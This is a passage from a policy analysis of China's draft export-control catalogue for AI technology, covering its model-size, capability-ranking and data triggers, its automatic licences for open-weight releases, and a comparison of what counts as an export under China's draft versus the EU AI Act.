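### The draft catalogue

Exporters may not export technologies that China's catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence for those it lists as restricted, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which covers an earlier revision of the catalogue. Technologies outside the catalogue need no licence, but the exporter must first register the contract.

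The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Rong:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The tests cover different models. Kimi K3 is over the size limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is under it but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test adjusts to progress better than a fixed size limit, but a developer that signs a contract when its model ranks eighth can't be sure the model will still be in the top ten at delivery.

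Training data can also bring a model under the controls. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the draft would restrict models trained on "important" Chinese data and prohibit exports of those trained on "core" data, whatever their size. "Important" and "core" are legal categories for data that affects national security.

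The draft favours open release. Models that developers have already published would be outside the controls, and future open releases could get an automatic licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A MOFCOM spokesperson said an automatic licence would let technology leave China almost as soon as the exporter reported it (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). For an ordinary licence, China's regulations give officials up to 30 working days to review the application, and up to 15 more to issue the licence after the exporter signs a contract.

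A developer could therefore publish a model to the whole world more easily than it could license the unpublished weights to one company in Singapore. BIS's former control 4E091 produced the same odd result in the United States. The Chinese approach makes some sense if China mainly wants to stop foreign companies from acquiring technology that others can't get, but it does little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

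The draft may treat hacking tools differently. It would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. If officials decided that a general-purpose model good at writing exploits was prohibited technology, its developer could not publish the weights, because an automatic licence cannot cover a prohibited export. If they applied the ban only to specialised tools, developers could still release models such as GLM-5.3 under an automatic licence. The final catalogue should make clear which reading applies, because that determines whether China's rules can stop a dangerous open-weight release.

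Yuyuan Tantian also reported, without naming the models, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which overstates what the announcement requires. The report does suggest that officials expect developers to register new open releases. Two weeks later Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also over the size limit. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) praised the release without mentioning registration.

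The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the licence requirements remain proposals and the registration duty continues.

### What each system controls

According to Xie and Huang, the MOFCOM spokesperson said that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. On this view, using a model through an API, app or website isn't an export, even if the model is restricted. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, though a developer that uses its own cloud there may get an automatic licence. The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's device, although their weights leave China. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the same distinction between using a service and receiving the technology behind it.

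The EU instead asks whether a developer is supplying a model on the European market, which covers access as well as weights.

| What a Chinese developer does | EU AI Act, if the model has systemic risk | China's draft catalogue, if the technology is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a German company's requests through an API | Covered | Not an export |
| Installs unpublished weights on the German company's servers | Covered | Export that needs a licence |
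| Runs the model on its own cloud in Singapore | Covered only if it serves the EU | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Covered if it offers them in the EU | Export with an automatic licence |

China's approach avoids the June order's problem of treating access as an export, but it also means the catalogue can't stop a hacker abroad from using a Chinese model through an API. Within China, separate rules have since 2023 required companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can also have foreign services blocked for breaking Chinese law.
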